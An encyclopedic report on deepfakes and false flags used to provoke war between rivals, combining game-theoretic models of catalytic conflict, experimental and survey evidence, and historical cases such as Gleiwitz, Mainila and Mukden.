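# AI-fabricated evidence and false flags meant to provoke conflict between others

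## What is a fabricated provocation between rivals?

A fabricated provocation is false evidence created by an outsider who wants two states or armed groups to fight. It suggests that one has attacked the other or is about to. Strategists have discussed the possibility since the early nuclear age. It has drawn new attention since about 2019, because AI can now produce voices, faces and images that pass for real.

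In an invented example, two neighbouring states, Orland and Vesk, both claim a river valley and keep troops there. A third state, Kestria, wants both armies tied down. Its intelligence service uses AI to fake a recording of Orland's army commander ordering a brigade to cross the river at dawn. An agent whom Vesk trusts passes the file to Vesk's general staff at midnight. Vesk will lose the bridges if the order is real and it waits. But if Vesk acts on a fake order, it will start a war, and Orland, which gave no such order, will see an unprovoked attack.

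Kestria is the provocateur, the third party that fabricates evidence to bring two others into conflict. Orland and Vesk are the rivals. A war that Kestria deliberately sets off between them is a catalytic conflict. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. The recording is a deepfake, meaning audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Some writers use the word more widely. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, also counts text, although people can forge a written order without AI.

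Vesk's officers now face a problem of attribution, the judgement of who was responsible for an act or a fabrication. They must decide whether Orland's commander spoke these words and, if he did not, who wants Vesk to think he did. Provenance, a checkable record of where the file came from and how it has changed since, would help them, but a file smuggled out by a secret agent seldom has one. Suppose too that Vesk sees through the forgery and, a year later, intercepts a genuine order to attack. Orland's government can point to the old fake and claim that the new recording is also fake. The advantage a guilty party gains by calling genuine evidence fake is known as the liar's dividend.

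If Kestria's commandos instead put on Orland uniforms and shelled a Vesk outpost, they would be carrying out a false flag, an act done so that someone else gets the blame. (The phrase later came to describe a naval ruse in which a ship flew another country's colours to get close to its target.) If Vesk's own government coveted the valley and made the recording itself, the recording would be a pretext, a staged or invented grievance used to justify a war its maker already wants.

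### Pretexts, propaganda and outsiders

People often use "false flag" for all of these, and the looseness causes real trouble when someone asks how often such deceptions work.

In 1939 Nazi Germany faked a Polish attack at Gleiwitz, on its own side of the border, and used it to justify invading Poland. Germany was both the forger of the attack and its supposed victim. The fraud failed to persuade opinion abroad, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion. This failure did not protect Poland, because the men who ordered the invasion had never believed the story.

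Wartime propaganda differs from a fabricated provocation between rivals. In mid-March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake appeared on social media in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. The survey *Face Deepfakes* (2025) gives it as an example of propaganda. Whoever made it, the message served Russia, and the two sides were already at war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* lists other uses in conflict: legitimising wars and uprisings, falsifying orders, undermining popular support, polarising societies, dividing allies and discrediting leaders. A provocateur could use most of these techniques, but the list does not include starting a war between two other parties.

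An episode from 2016 comes close to a fabricated provocation between rivals, although it involved no AI. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the report as fiction. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, opens with this story in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. An outsider had invented a threat between two nuclear-armed states, but nothing in the account shows that the site's owners wanted a war, and the damage went no further than an angry tweet. Still, a minister publicly answered a nuclear threat before anyone had established that it existed.

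This report focuses mainly on an outsider's deception of two rivals because the truth can stop it. If Vesk is shown before dawn that the recording is fake, it loses its reason to attack, and Orland would gladly help with the proof. Proving to the German government that Gleiwitz was a fraud would have changed nothing, because that government had staged it. Every defence that relies on finding out what really happened, from forensic analysis to a phone call between generals, therefore has its best chance when an outsider has deceived both rivals. Some cases are mixed. A faction in Vesk that has always wanted the valley might suspect that Kestria's recording is fake and still use it as a pretext to attack.

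Pretexts and propaganda are still useful evidence, partly because there are many more examples of them. If an outsider's deception worked perfectly, historians would record the result as an ordinary war. Pretexts show how people stage attacks and how others catch them. For example, in the days before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, several videos that purported to show Ukrainian attacks on Russia carried metadata with the wrong dates. Propaganda shows how far a fake travels and who believes it. Neither can show whether a general staff would go to war because of a fake. A government that does not want a war has every reason to check the evidence, whereas a pretext only has to give the public a story for a war their government already wants. Counting Gleiwitz as a successful provocation therefore overstates what forged evidence can do.

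### What the provocateur forges

Fabrications also differ in what exactly is false, and this matters for the defence because each kind calls for a different check.

The provocateur can carry out a real attack and make someone else appear responsible. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous weapons and nuclear stability, describes two states in a hypothetical limited conventional war. A third party hacks one state's autonomous system and uses it to attack targets that both sides had so far left alone. The victim has real wreckage as evidence of an attack, and its mistake would be misidentification, or blaming the wrong party. In the Modern War Institute essay, Johnson describes a harsher version, a "double-sided" attack in which the provocateur strikes both states and convinces each that the other did it.

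Someone can fabricate a provocation without staging an attack, by forging a record of an act that never happened. In 2017, a fabricated video circulated on Russian social media, alleging that an American B-52 bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Anyone in Lithuania could check the claim by going to the building. Forgeries like this are harder to check when witnesses can't reach the place, such as a closed border zone or the open sea.

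Fabricated provocations can also be forged communications, such as orders, threats or private conversations. In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake of another country's senior commanders plotting a first strike. The hackers leak it into the intended victim's intelligence systems, which use AI to collect and sort material. The victim has no attack site to inspect because the supposed attack hasn't happened yet, and a denial would prove little because a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too. A forgery can also be an edited version of a real message. In 1870, Otto von Bismarck cut the Ems Dispatch so that it sounded like an insult to France, though he was a party to the war that followed, not an outsider.

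Finally, a provocateur can forge a sensor reading, such as a radar track, a satellite image or a ship's reported position. A successful forgery causes a false alarm, in which the victim perceives an attack, or preparations for one, when there is none. False alarms can also have natural causes. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, mentions the worry that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. In another of Johnson's scenarios, a third party floods social media and open-source mapping platforms with false satellite images and location data that suggest one state is moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other state can compare these images with those from its own satellites, if it has any. Corrupting a military's own sensors would be far more persuasive, but also far harder.

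In practice, these kinds of fabrication overlap. An analyst treats a faked satellite picture as a sensor reading, while people who see it on the news treat it as a record of an act. A serious forger would also combine kinds so that each seems to confirm the others. In 2014, residents of St Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of toxic fumes from a chemical plant explosion that had not happened. Fake news outlets carried the same story, and a YouTube video showed a masked man, supposedly an Islamic State fighter, beside looping footage of a blast. Residents who doubted the text messages and looked for a second source would have found these false reports.

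### From small bombs to forged evidence

The worry originally involved real bombs. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called the added danger from each additional nuclear state the "nth-country problem". Novelists imagined such scenarios early on, and Schelling's article discusses several thrillers of the period, including Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which an Albanian bomb on Naples and a bomb of unknown origin on Tel Aviv lead, by way of Cairo and Washington, to American retaliation against Russia.

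Schelling thought that such stories skipped the important and difficult step, which was explaining how an accident or a piece of "mischief", his word for what a provocateur does, would lead to war. He argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An explosion of unknown origin kills people, but a war between the superpowers begins only when one of their governments decides to strike, and it would decide in haste only if it believed that striking first gave an enormous advantage. On this view, governments should not only prevent mischief but also build forces that can survive an attack, so that they have time to find out what happened. Schelling also proposed that after possible third-party mischief the two superpowers should have some way to assure each other that neither was treating it as an attack by the other.

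Two years later Kobe (1962) devoted an article to the subject, *A theory of catalytic war*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The strategist Herman Kahn was less worried about small nuclear powers. In 1966, in *Nuclear Proliferation and Rules of Retaliation*, he argued that even twenty or thirty nuclear states might not raise the chance of a catastrophic US–Soviet war "very much, if at all". Kahn asked readers to imagine that the guerrilla leader Che Guevara had two nuclear missiles and fired them at New York and Washington. In Kahn's scenario, the United States would retaliate decisively, other small nuclear powers would review how they controlled their weapons, and international life might go on much as before. He also expected most nuclear states to learn to respond in a measured way instead of firing everything at once.

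The example is less reassuring than it looks because everyone in it knows who fired, which is what a provocateur tries to hide. The objection is weaker against Kahn's point about measured response, since a government that can delay its response has time to investigate whose missile it was. Kahn also did not press the case very hard. He accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was a danger and spent most of the article on ways to contain it.

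No catalytic nuclear war ever took place, and many came to regard the concept as unworkable. Johnson (2021) set out to revive it in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. A Cold War provocateur had to own a nuclear weapon, or at least explode something that looked like one. Johnson argues that AI-assisted digital deception is becoming a more accessible route than acquiring a weapon or building a "dirty bomb". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* had made a related argument two years earlier, with more attention to conventional wars that a third party widens until they threaten to become nuclear. Johnson took the idea further in a book, *AI and the Bomb*. Arms Control Today's review of the book, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), points out that this changes the old nth-country problem, because states without nuclear weapons and non-state groups might exploit the arsenals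 of nuclear powers.

Johnson says his scenarios are invented, and none of the real incidents he discusses alongside them ended in war. Together they show that a fabricated provocation between rivals is conceivable and that some of its parts already exist, but not how likely it is.

### Who would want this, and why

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer named the most familiar motive "bait and bleed", a strategy in which a state induces its rivals to fight a long war of attrition against each other while it stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains for a way to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs. She wanted her "hands free" for unfinished business elsewhere. Mearsheimer distinguishes this from "bloodletting", where the rivals have gone to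 war on their own and the outsider only encourages them to continue.

Bait and bleed does not require forgery. Flattery, promises and honest encouragement may be enough, and they carry less risk, because two rivals who discover that someone forged evidence to make them fight have a strong reason to turn on the forger together. A baiter wants its rivals exhausted and itself unharmed. A long conventional war might achieve that, but a nearby nuclear exchange probably would not, because the fallout and lost trade would harm the baiter too.

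Some provocations have a narrower aim than starting a war. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence recruited agents to bomb British, American and Egyptian targets in Egypt and let local groups take the blame, hoping the disorder would persuade Britain to keep its troops at the Suez Canal. The plan did not require a war between Britain and Egypt. At the other extreme, Johnson worries about groups with an apocalyptic worldview, which would want a catastrophe for its own sake and are hard to deter.

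States are the most capable of fabricating a provocation. They have intelligence services, agents whom the other side trusts and long files on how their rivals think. They also have territory and leaders that the victim could retaliate against. Armed groups have less to lose but fewer means. Johnson concedes that an attack on early-warning satellites or radars is probably beyond the less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier. Individuals can do the least against military systems, but they can do quite a lot to sway public opinion. They may not even want a war, since a hoaxer may be after money or attention. Officers may also act without their government's knowledge, as Japanese officers did in 1931 when they blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, creating a pretext for seizing the region.

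These actors can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In Johnson's deepfake scenario, the state that wants the war hires hackers to make the video, so a victim who traces it to the hackers has found the forgers but may still not know who the provocateur is.

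## Why would two rivals fight over a third party's lie?

Two parties who both want peace can still fight if each fears that the other will strike first. Schelling gave the example of a homeowner who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each suspects that the other might shoot first. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), the economist Sandeep Baliga explains that each "becomes aggressive because they fear the other party's aggression". Economists call such actions strategic complements because each side's reason to be aggressive grows as it expects more aggression from the other.

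If fear alone can start the fight, a third party who can raise that fear may be able to start it. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) works out when this is possible.

### The spiral of fear

In their model, the leaders of two countries choose at the same moment between a hawkish action and a dovish one. A hawkish action might be an attack, an arms build-up or sending troops into disputed territory. Each leader knows their own cost of being hawkish but not the other's. A leader with a very low cost will be hawkish whatever the other does, and one with a very high cost never will. Moderates, whose costs fall in between, are hawkish if they think the other side probably will be.

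Committed hawks may be rare, but neither leader can rule out facing one. Moderates who are nearly hawks therefore arm as a precaution. Slightly more peaceful moderates know this and arm too, and the fear spreads to leaders with higher and higher costs in what Baliga and Sjöström call a "hawkish cascade". Reassurance spreads in the opposite direction, starting from the committed doves. The two cascades meet at a cutoff, and leaders whose cost is below it are hawkish while the rest are dovish.

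The provocateur in this model wants one country's leader to be hawkish and the other country to stay passive. He knows the first leader's cost, perhaps because he is a political insider. Before the leaders choose, he sends a public message. The message is "cheap talk", meaning it is free to send and proves nothing. Everyone also knows what he wants, so it seems odd at first that anyone would listen.

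The rivals listen to the provocateur because provoking them helps him only in some circumstances. Baliga and Sjöström's main example is the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence agency, which they describe as wanting a more aggressive Pakistan. If Pakistan's leader already means to attack India, a provocation only puts India on guard. If the leader would never fight, it makes India more aggressive and gains the ISI nothing. The ISI gains only when the leader is a "weak moderate", who would stay peaceful if left alone but will turn hawkish if India looks threatening. India can follow this reasoning, so it takes the provocation as a sign that Pakistan's leader is about to turn hawkish, and does so itself. Pakistan's leader expects that and turns hawkish as well. Each side is right about the other, but Pakistan's leader would have stayed peaceful without the provocation.

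Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants they describe as ISI-sponsored. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which distracted the army from suppressing militant groups at home. The theory was partly built to explain these events, so its fit with them is only weak evidence for it.

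In the model, a provocateur does damage even when he keeps quiet. India infers from his silence that Pakistan's leader is not a weak moderate. Since a weak moderate would have stayed peaceful, India has more reason to expect aggression. Both countries would be better off without the provocateur, and so would hawkish leaders who share his aims.

The leaders can't simply agree to ignore the provocateur, because each wants the other to stand down, whatever they plan to do themselves. An appeal for calm therefore reveals nothing about the intentions of the leader who makes it. Leaders may also lose support at home if they look weak. When Baliga and Sjöström add a large enough reward for standing up to a provocation, their model no longer has a peaceful outcome, so no agreement to stay calm would hold.

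### A worked example

In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025) assigned points to the game's outcomes so that people could play it for money. With Orland and Vesk as the players, Vesk earns the following points, where c is its private cost of being hawkish.

| | Orland is hawkish | Orland is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Vesk is hawkish** | 95 − c | 105 − c |
| **Vesk is dovish** | 10 | 95 |

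Vesk gains only 10 points, before costs, by attacking a peaceful Orland, but loses 85 if it stays peaceful while Orland attacks. Because the loss is so much larger than the gain, the two sides' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each side has more reason to attack when it thinks the other is more likely to.

Let q be the chance, as Vesk sees it, that Orland will be hawkish. A hawkish Vesk can expect 105 − 10q − c points and a dovish Vesk 95 − 85q. Being hawkish is therefore better when

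c < 10 + 75q.

Costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 95. A country with a cost below 10 is always hawkish and one with a cost above 85 never is. For the about 79% of costs in between, the choice depends on q.

At least 10.5% of countries are hawkish, because that share has costs below 10. Once Vesk knows this, it is hawkish at any cost below about 18. Orland can work that out, so its own cutoff rises to about 24, and so on. Starting from the doves, the cutoff falls from 85 to about 77, then to about 71. Both sequences converge on the same cutoff, x. At that cutoff, each country is hawkish with probability x/95, so x must equal 10 + 75x/95. This gives x = 47.5, which makes each country hawkish half the time.

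Now Kestria's fake recording reaches Vesk's general staff and raises q from 0.5 to 0.8. Vesk's cutoff rises to 10 + 75 × 0.8 = 70, and the chance that Vesk is hawkish rises from 50% to about 74%.

The forgery changes Vesk's decision only if its cost lies between 47.5 and 70, which is true of about 24% of possible Vesks. If the cost is lower, Vesk would have attacked anyway, and if it is higher, Vesk holds back despite the recording. A provocateur who knows its victim well can aim for this range, but one who is guessing will often produce a forgery that doesn't change the victim's decision.

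Orland may then react to Vesk. If it sees that Vesk now has a 74% chance of being hawkish, its own cutoff rises to about 65 and its chance of being hawkish to 69%, although nobody has shown Orland a fake. Before the forgery, the chance that both countries were hawkish was 25%. It rises to about 37% if Orland notices nothing, and to about 51% if Orland sees Vesk's alarm. Much of the danger therefore comes from Orland's response to Vesk's real preparations.

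### When provocation fails

Fear sometimes makes people back down instead of becoming aggressive, as when a driver swerves because the oncoming driver will not. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when each side has less reason to be aggressive the more aggression it expects from the other.

Suppose we reverse two numbers in the example, so that Vesk gains 85 points by attacking a peaceful Orland and loses only 10 by staying peaceful when Orland attacks. Vesk should now be hawkish when c is below 85 − 75q. The equilibrium cutoff is still 47.5, but the same recording, by raising q to 0.8, lowers Vesk's cutoff to 25 and its chance of being hawkish to about 26%, so Vesk will probably back down instead of starting the war Kestria wanted.

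Baliga and Sjöström prove that the hawkish provocateur in their model is powerless in this situation. He wants one leader to be hawkish and the opponent to be dovish. Any message that made the opponent more hawkish would make his chosen leader back down, and he wants neither. He would therefore always send the calmer message, so nobody would learn anything from it.

They connect the two cases with a familiar contrast in international relations. Many scholars think a spiral of fear led to the First World War, whereas a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler in the 1930s. Real governments often don't know which situation they are in. During the Cold War, people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. In the model, provocation still works when the rivals have a small doubt of this kind, but it stops working if the opponent is likely enough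 to back down.

A provocateur who doesn't know how willing the leader is to fight gains more from provocation when both sides are already likely to be hawkish. In calmer times the attempt can backfire, because the opponent may take a harder line while that leader stays peaceful. An outsider such as Kestria, which cannot tell how willing Vesk's cabinet is to fight, would do best to wait until a crisis is already under way.

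### Testing the model on people

Evdokimov and Garfagnini tested the game on 200 students in Mexico City in 2015. About half first played it with no third party. The others played in groups of three, where the third player was either a provocateur, who gained if Player 1 was hawkish, or a peacemaker, who wanted both players to be dovish. Everyone knew what the third player wanted. The third player saw Player 1's cost and then publicly announced one of the two actions, which the instructions called A and B. Each student played twelve paid rounds, with new partners and roles assigned at random, and then twelve more after the researchers added or removed the third player. The main results come from the first twelve.

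Players were hawkish 36.4% of the time with no third party, 33.8% with a provocateur and 18.5% with a peacemaker. The peacemaker clearly reduced hawkish play, but the researchers could not distinguish the provocateur's effect from chance.

Yet individual messages changed behaviour. The table shows how often players were hawkish after each kind of message, adjusted for the players' costs. The overall figures are unadjusted.

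| Third party | Messages that were hawkish | Hawkish play after a hawkish message | Hawkish play after a dovish message | Hawkish play overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 36.4% |
| Provocateur | 49.5% | 46.1% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Peacemaker | 8.9% | 57.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |

The provocateurs called for aggression only about half the time. Their hawkish messages raised hawkish play about ten percentage points above the adjusted baseline of 35.9%, and their dovish messages lowered it about thirteen points below, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Peacemakers almost always called for peace, so their messages did not cancel out in this way.

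The model predicted that provocateurs would send hawkish messages only when Player 1 was a weak moderate, about 11% of the time. Instead, their messages had no clear relation to Player 1's cost, so the other players could learn nothing from a hawkish message about what Player 1 would do, but they still responded to it. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages acted as focal points, an idea that goes back to Schelling. A public suggestion draws everyone's attention to one course of action. Most players in this game do best by matching their opponent, so if they expect their opponent to follow the suggestion, they have reason to follow it too.

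This result is less reassuring than the 33.8% average suggests. The provocateurs did badly largely because they spent half their messages calling for peace. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that an even split may have seemed less biased to the provocateurs, and that players might have paid less attention to someone who always urged aggression, though the experiment can't show how much less.

Practice weakened the effect but did not remove it. Another 51 students first played the game without a provocateur, then with one. They were hawkish 49% of the time after a hawkish message and 37% after a dovish one. That gap of 12 points compares with 23 among newcomers.

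### From a classroom to a general staff

Forged evidence differs from cheap talk in ways that mostly help the forger. The provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model speaks openly, and after the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, Indian officials did distinguish between the ISI and Pakistan's civilian government. But Baliga and Sjöström point out that provocateurs gain extra power when others cannot tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. A forged order from Orland's commander is an extreme case, because Vesk does not know that any provocateur is involved. Secrecy also lets Kestria deliver its recording to Vesk alone. In the model, cheap talk has to be public to work, because nobody would trust a private word from someone with such an obvious motive.

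However, Vesk can doubt a forgery's factual claim. For a recording to raise Vesk's estimate of the chance that Orland is about to attack from 50% to 80%, Vesk must think the recording is four times as likely to turn up if Orland is about to attack as if it isn't. Suppose Vesk's spies would obtain such a recording in 20% of real attacks, and Vesk thinks a convincing fake would reach it in 5% of the cases where Orland plans nothing. The ratio is four, so Vesk's estimate rises to 80%. If AI makes fakes so common that Vesk puts the second figure at 20% too, the recording doesn't change Vesk's estimate. Easy forgery therefore helps a provocateur most while the victim still underestimates how common it is. Afterwards Vesk is harder to fool, but it may also dismiss a genuine warning.

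Students also differ from cabinets. They received about 14 US dollars on average, and they could not delay their decision, telephone the other side or ask an expert whether a message was true, as a cabinet can. But they also had no dead soldiers to avenge and faced no angry public. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. Even with no third party, the students were hawkish 36% of the time, while the theory predicts 50%, so the worked example is better evidence of the direction of a forgery's effect than of its size.

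### Would people retaliate on doubtful evidence?

Several survey experiments come closer to the real decision. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) asked 2,025 Americans whether to retaliate for hypothetical cyberattacks on the United States, and against whom, while varying how sure the government was about the attacker. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40% certain that it was the United Kingdom in another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but how much it fell depended on the suspect and on the respondent's political party. A provocateur would presumably have more success framing a country's old enemy than its friend.

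Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also varied the timing of the attribution. Late attribution and uncertain attribution both reduced support for retaliation, after physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. This works against a forger, because the victim's public becomes less eager to hit back if the victim admits doubt or takes weeks to reach a conclusion.

Denials have mixed effects. In a separate paper, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that when an attacker can deny its role, retaliation becomes more likely but milder. *Denying the Obvious*, a study of covert actions whose culprit is obvious, found that some people believe the culprit's denial anyway, which can make it harder for the victim's government to rally support for a response. A truthful denial from a framed rival might weaken support at least as much, though the study did not test this.

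All of this concerns how people respond when the government is uncertain. A successful forgery would make the government certain of something false, and people might then support retaliation as readily as after a real attack. Public opinion is also only one influence on a cabinet, and a weak one if the cabinet has to decide within hours.

It is also unclear whether AI video persuades people more than older kinds of forgery do. *Let's Get Reel*, a 2026 preprint, presented a foreign-policy scenario to survey respondents in different formats and found that an AI-generated video moved their policy preferences no more than a long plain text did. Both had more effect than a short text. This suggests that a detailed story matters more than video, but the respondents saw scenarios rather than purported evidence, so a fake recording might still persuade people where a fake transcript would not.

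A recent military exercise suggests otherwise. In late 2025 NATO tested how deepfakes affect experienced operational planners, using fakes made by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Rauschenbach, who heads the company's public sector business, writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the planners had accurate reports showing no imminent threat, yet ordered military action because of a fabricated news video. Her account doesn't give the number of participants or mention a comparison group that worked without the video. People in an exercise also expect something to happen, so the planners may have taken the video as a cue to act. Still, they were professionals with accurate information, which is enough to rule out the assumption that training alone protects a staff.

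Corrections can help, at least with the public. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (2025) reports face-to-face experiments in Punjab, Pakistan, and Uttar Pradesh, India, where unfounded rumours have often preceded mob violence against minorities. Corrections that made such rumours less credible reduced support for the violence, even among people who disliked the targeted group. But exposing a fake may not undo all its effects. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake. Most of that damage had faded by the end of the week, but that is too late for a government that has to decide how to respond the same night.

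### Four links in a chain

For a fabrication to set two rivals fighting, the victim must notice it, believe it, blame the rival for it and act before checking. The plan fails if any of these steps fails. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the plan would work about 6% of the time. At 80% per step, it would work about 41% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, but because the chances multiply, a government that improves its defences at a single step can make the whole plan much less likely to work.

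Getting a fake noticed is hard, because intelligence staffs receive far more material than senior officers can read. A forger can give it to a source the victim already trusts, or publish it and hope it spreads, though publishing also lets the rival see and deny it.

Whether the victim believes a lie depends on what it already expects. A recording of Orland's commander ordering an attack is easier to believe when Orland's troops are already at the river, which is also when fear is most likely to make Vesk strike first.

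When the provocateur stages a real attack, Vesk still has to decide who was responsible, and it can blame the wrong party even though it is right that the attack happened. A forged recording of an order from Orland removes that separate decision, because anyone who believes the recording also believes that Orland is responsible.

The model and the laboratory game are least useful for explaining why a rival would act before checking, because their players cannot check anything. In the AWD News case, the first three links seem to have held, but Pakistan's minister responded only with a tweet, which left Israel time to deny the story. Vesk has less time to check, because it will lose the bridges at dawn if the order is real. If its army could retake them, or hold the far bank without them, the general staff could wait until morning.

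## What do past false flags and forgeries show?

In July 1697 several Native American men attacked an Englishwoman and her three children at a spring in Aquia, Virginia. They scalped and stabbed the mother and beat the children almost to death. The colonists assumed the attackers were Piscataway, a neighbouring people with whom they had a treaty and a profitable trade. *How to Start a War* (Maddox, 2016) reconstructs what happened next from colonial court papers. The local sheriff arrested eight Piscataway, who admitted under threat of hanging that they had worked with a man named Esquire Tom. When their emperor came to the courthouse, they wept and said that an agent of the Iroquois, a rival nation to the north, had promised Tom a reward for killing a colonist and pinning the death on the Piscataway. The Iroquois hoped the English and the Piscataway would fight and weaken each other, so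 that they could take the land.

If the confession was true, an outsider had tried to start a catalytic conflict with a false flag, and three of the four links held: the colonists noticed the attack, took it at face value and blamed the Piscataway. But Maryland's governor, Francis Nicholson, checked before he acted. He pursued the individuals responsible rather than the whole people, sent out more patrols and consulted his counterparts in Virginia. The sheriff complained to him that the county was "so Dam'd full of lyes" that he hardly knew how to act. The weakness in the evidence for the plot is that it rests on the word of men who faced hanging and had good reason to blame a distant enemy.

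In the better-known false flags of the twentieth century, by contrast, the state that staged the attack also claimed to be its victim, and it usually had an army ready to attack.

### Did the decision for war come first?

Hitler had decided on a conflict with Poland months before Germany staged the attack at Gleiwitz on 31 August 1939. On 22 August, he told his commanders that he had made the decision that spring. His remaining fear, according to the notes in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, was that somebody would propose mediation at the last moment. PHDN, a French website on the history of Nazi crimes, quotes a second, unsigned set of notes in which Hitler promises a "propagandist cause" for the war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not".

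The timetable supports the same conclusion. According to TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident*, the invasion was originally set for 26 August and the staged Polish attacks for the night before. When Hitler postponed the invasion until 1 September, the staged attacks moved too. Alfred Naujocks, the SS officer who led the raid on Gleiwitz's radio station, described the wait in an affidavit that the Nuremberg prosecutors read into the trial record, now on PHDN (1945). After a fortnight in the town, he asked Reinhard Heydrich, a senior SS chief, for permission to return to Berlin, but he had to stay. Heydrich telephoned the code word at noon on 31 August, and the raid was to begin at eight that evening.

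The German historian Runzheimer traced police officers, neighbours and the station's former manager for *Der Überfall auf den Sender Gleiwitz im Jahre 1939* ("The raid on the Gleiwitz radio station in 1939"), the fullest study of the raid. According to the staff, five men in civilian clothes walked in shortly before eight, tied everyone's hands and demanded to know how to get on the air. The technician on duty refused to help, even when they beat him. The men found a microphone kept for thunderstorm announcements and used it to read an appeal, partly in Polish, declaring that the station was in Polish hands. According to Maddox, they failed to connect to the line to Berlin, so only local listeners heard it. The SS also wanted a corpse and chose Franciszek Honiok, whom HistoryNet describes as an ethnic Pole living in Germany who supported Polish causes.

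Heydrich had told Naujocks that he needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks for the foreign press and for propaganda at home. History Hit's *How a False Flag Sparked World War Two* recounts that German stations carried the story within hours and that the BBC broadcast reports of it. But Runzheimer concludes that the Gleiwitz raid neither set off the war nor persuaded any foreign power that Poland had started it. Maddox writes that Hitler used the incident in his speech of 1 September, but Runzheimer found that Hitler mentioned fourteen border incidents, three of them very serious, and never named Gleiwitz.

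The regime's story was also inconsistent. Newspapers first blamed Polish insurgents, and a German monthly added Polish soldiers only in October. Early reports claimed that prisoners had been taken, but no trial followed, and the authorities never published the dead man's name or photograph. Anyone with a map could also have doubted that attackers had crossed the border and reached the station. It stood behind bunkers and guards, five kilometres from the border at the nearest point and thirteen from the only stretch where men might have slipped across, in a district full of German police and troops. Little of this affected the outcome, because German forces were in Poland by the next morning. Maddox concedes that it is probably impossible to measure how ordinary Germans took the story.

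The deception was fully exposed only six years later, after Germany had lost the war, and some details are still disputed. In many accounts, including one from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the raiders wore Polish uniforms. Runzheimer argues that the uniforms belonged to a different staged incident, at a customs post. The Nuremberg prosecutors also had to be careful about forgery. They held three records of Hitler's August speech but offered only two in evidence. The third had reached them through an American newspaperman, and PHDN preserves their explanation that they could not prove how it had got from the note-taker to him.

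Three months after Gleiwitz, the Soviet Union staged a similar incident at Mainila, a village on its side of the Finnish border. Stalin had asked Finland to exchange territory that shielded Leningrad for land further north, and Finland had refused. On 26 November 1939, with a large Soviet force already in place, shells landed about eight hundred metres inside Soviet territory. Moscow announced that Finnish guns had killed Soviet soldiers. Finland replied that it had no artillery within twenty kilometres of the border and, according to the Hoover Institution, offered to accept a neutral investigation. Stalin refused, and the Red Army invaded four days after the shelling.

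Outsiders quickly saw through this false flag because of its timing. The British War Cabinet noted that the shells had supposedly fallen at 3.45 in the afternoon and that the Soviet government had a formal protest ready for the Finnish envoy by 8.30 the same evening. It thought it "highly probable that the incident had been foreseen". The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, expelled the Soviet Union, but Finland still lost about a tenth of its territory. The shelling also served a legal purpose even if nobody believed the Soviet account, because Moscow used the quarrel over it to get out of a non-aggression pact.

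A government deceived by a forger should welcome a neutral inquiry or an offer to mediate, because either could help it avoid an unnecessary war. Hitler feared an offer to mediate and Stalin refused an investigation, which suggests that neither had been deceived.

The bomb on the railway near Mukden in September 1931 is harder to classify. The Japanese officers who planted it had already decided to take Manchuria, but their government in Tokyo had not and did not know of the plot. The explosion did little damage, Japanese inspectors blamed Chinese nationalists after a sham investigation, and the army moved in. Ministers did accept the conquest after the fabrication, but mainly because the officers had already begun it. The Hoover Institution credits a League of Nations inquiry with exposing Japan's part in the scheme. The inquiry reported in October 1932, more than a year after the explosion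 and months after Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. Japan rejected the report and left the League.

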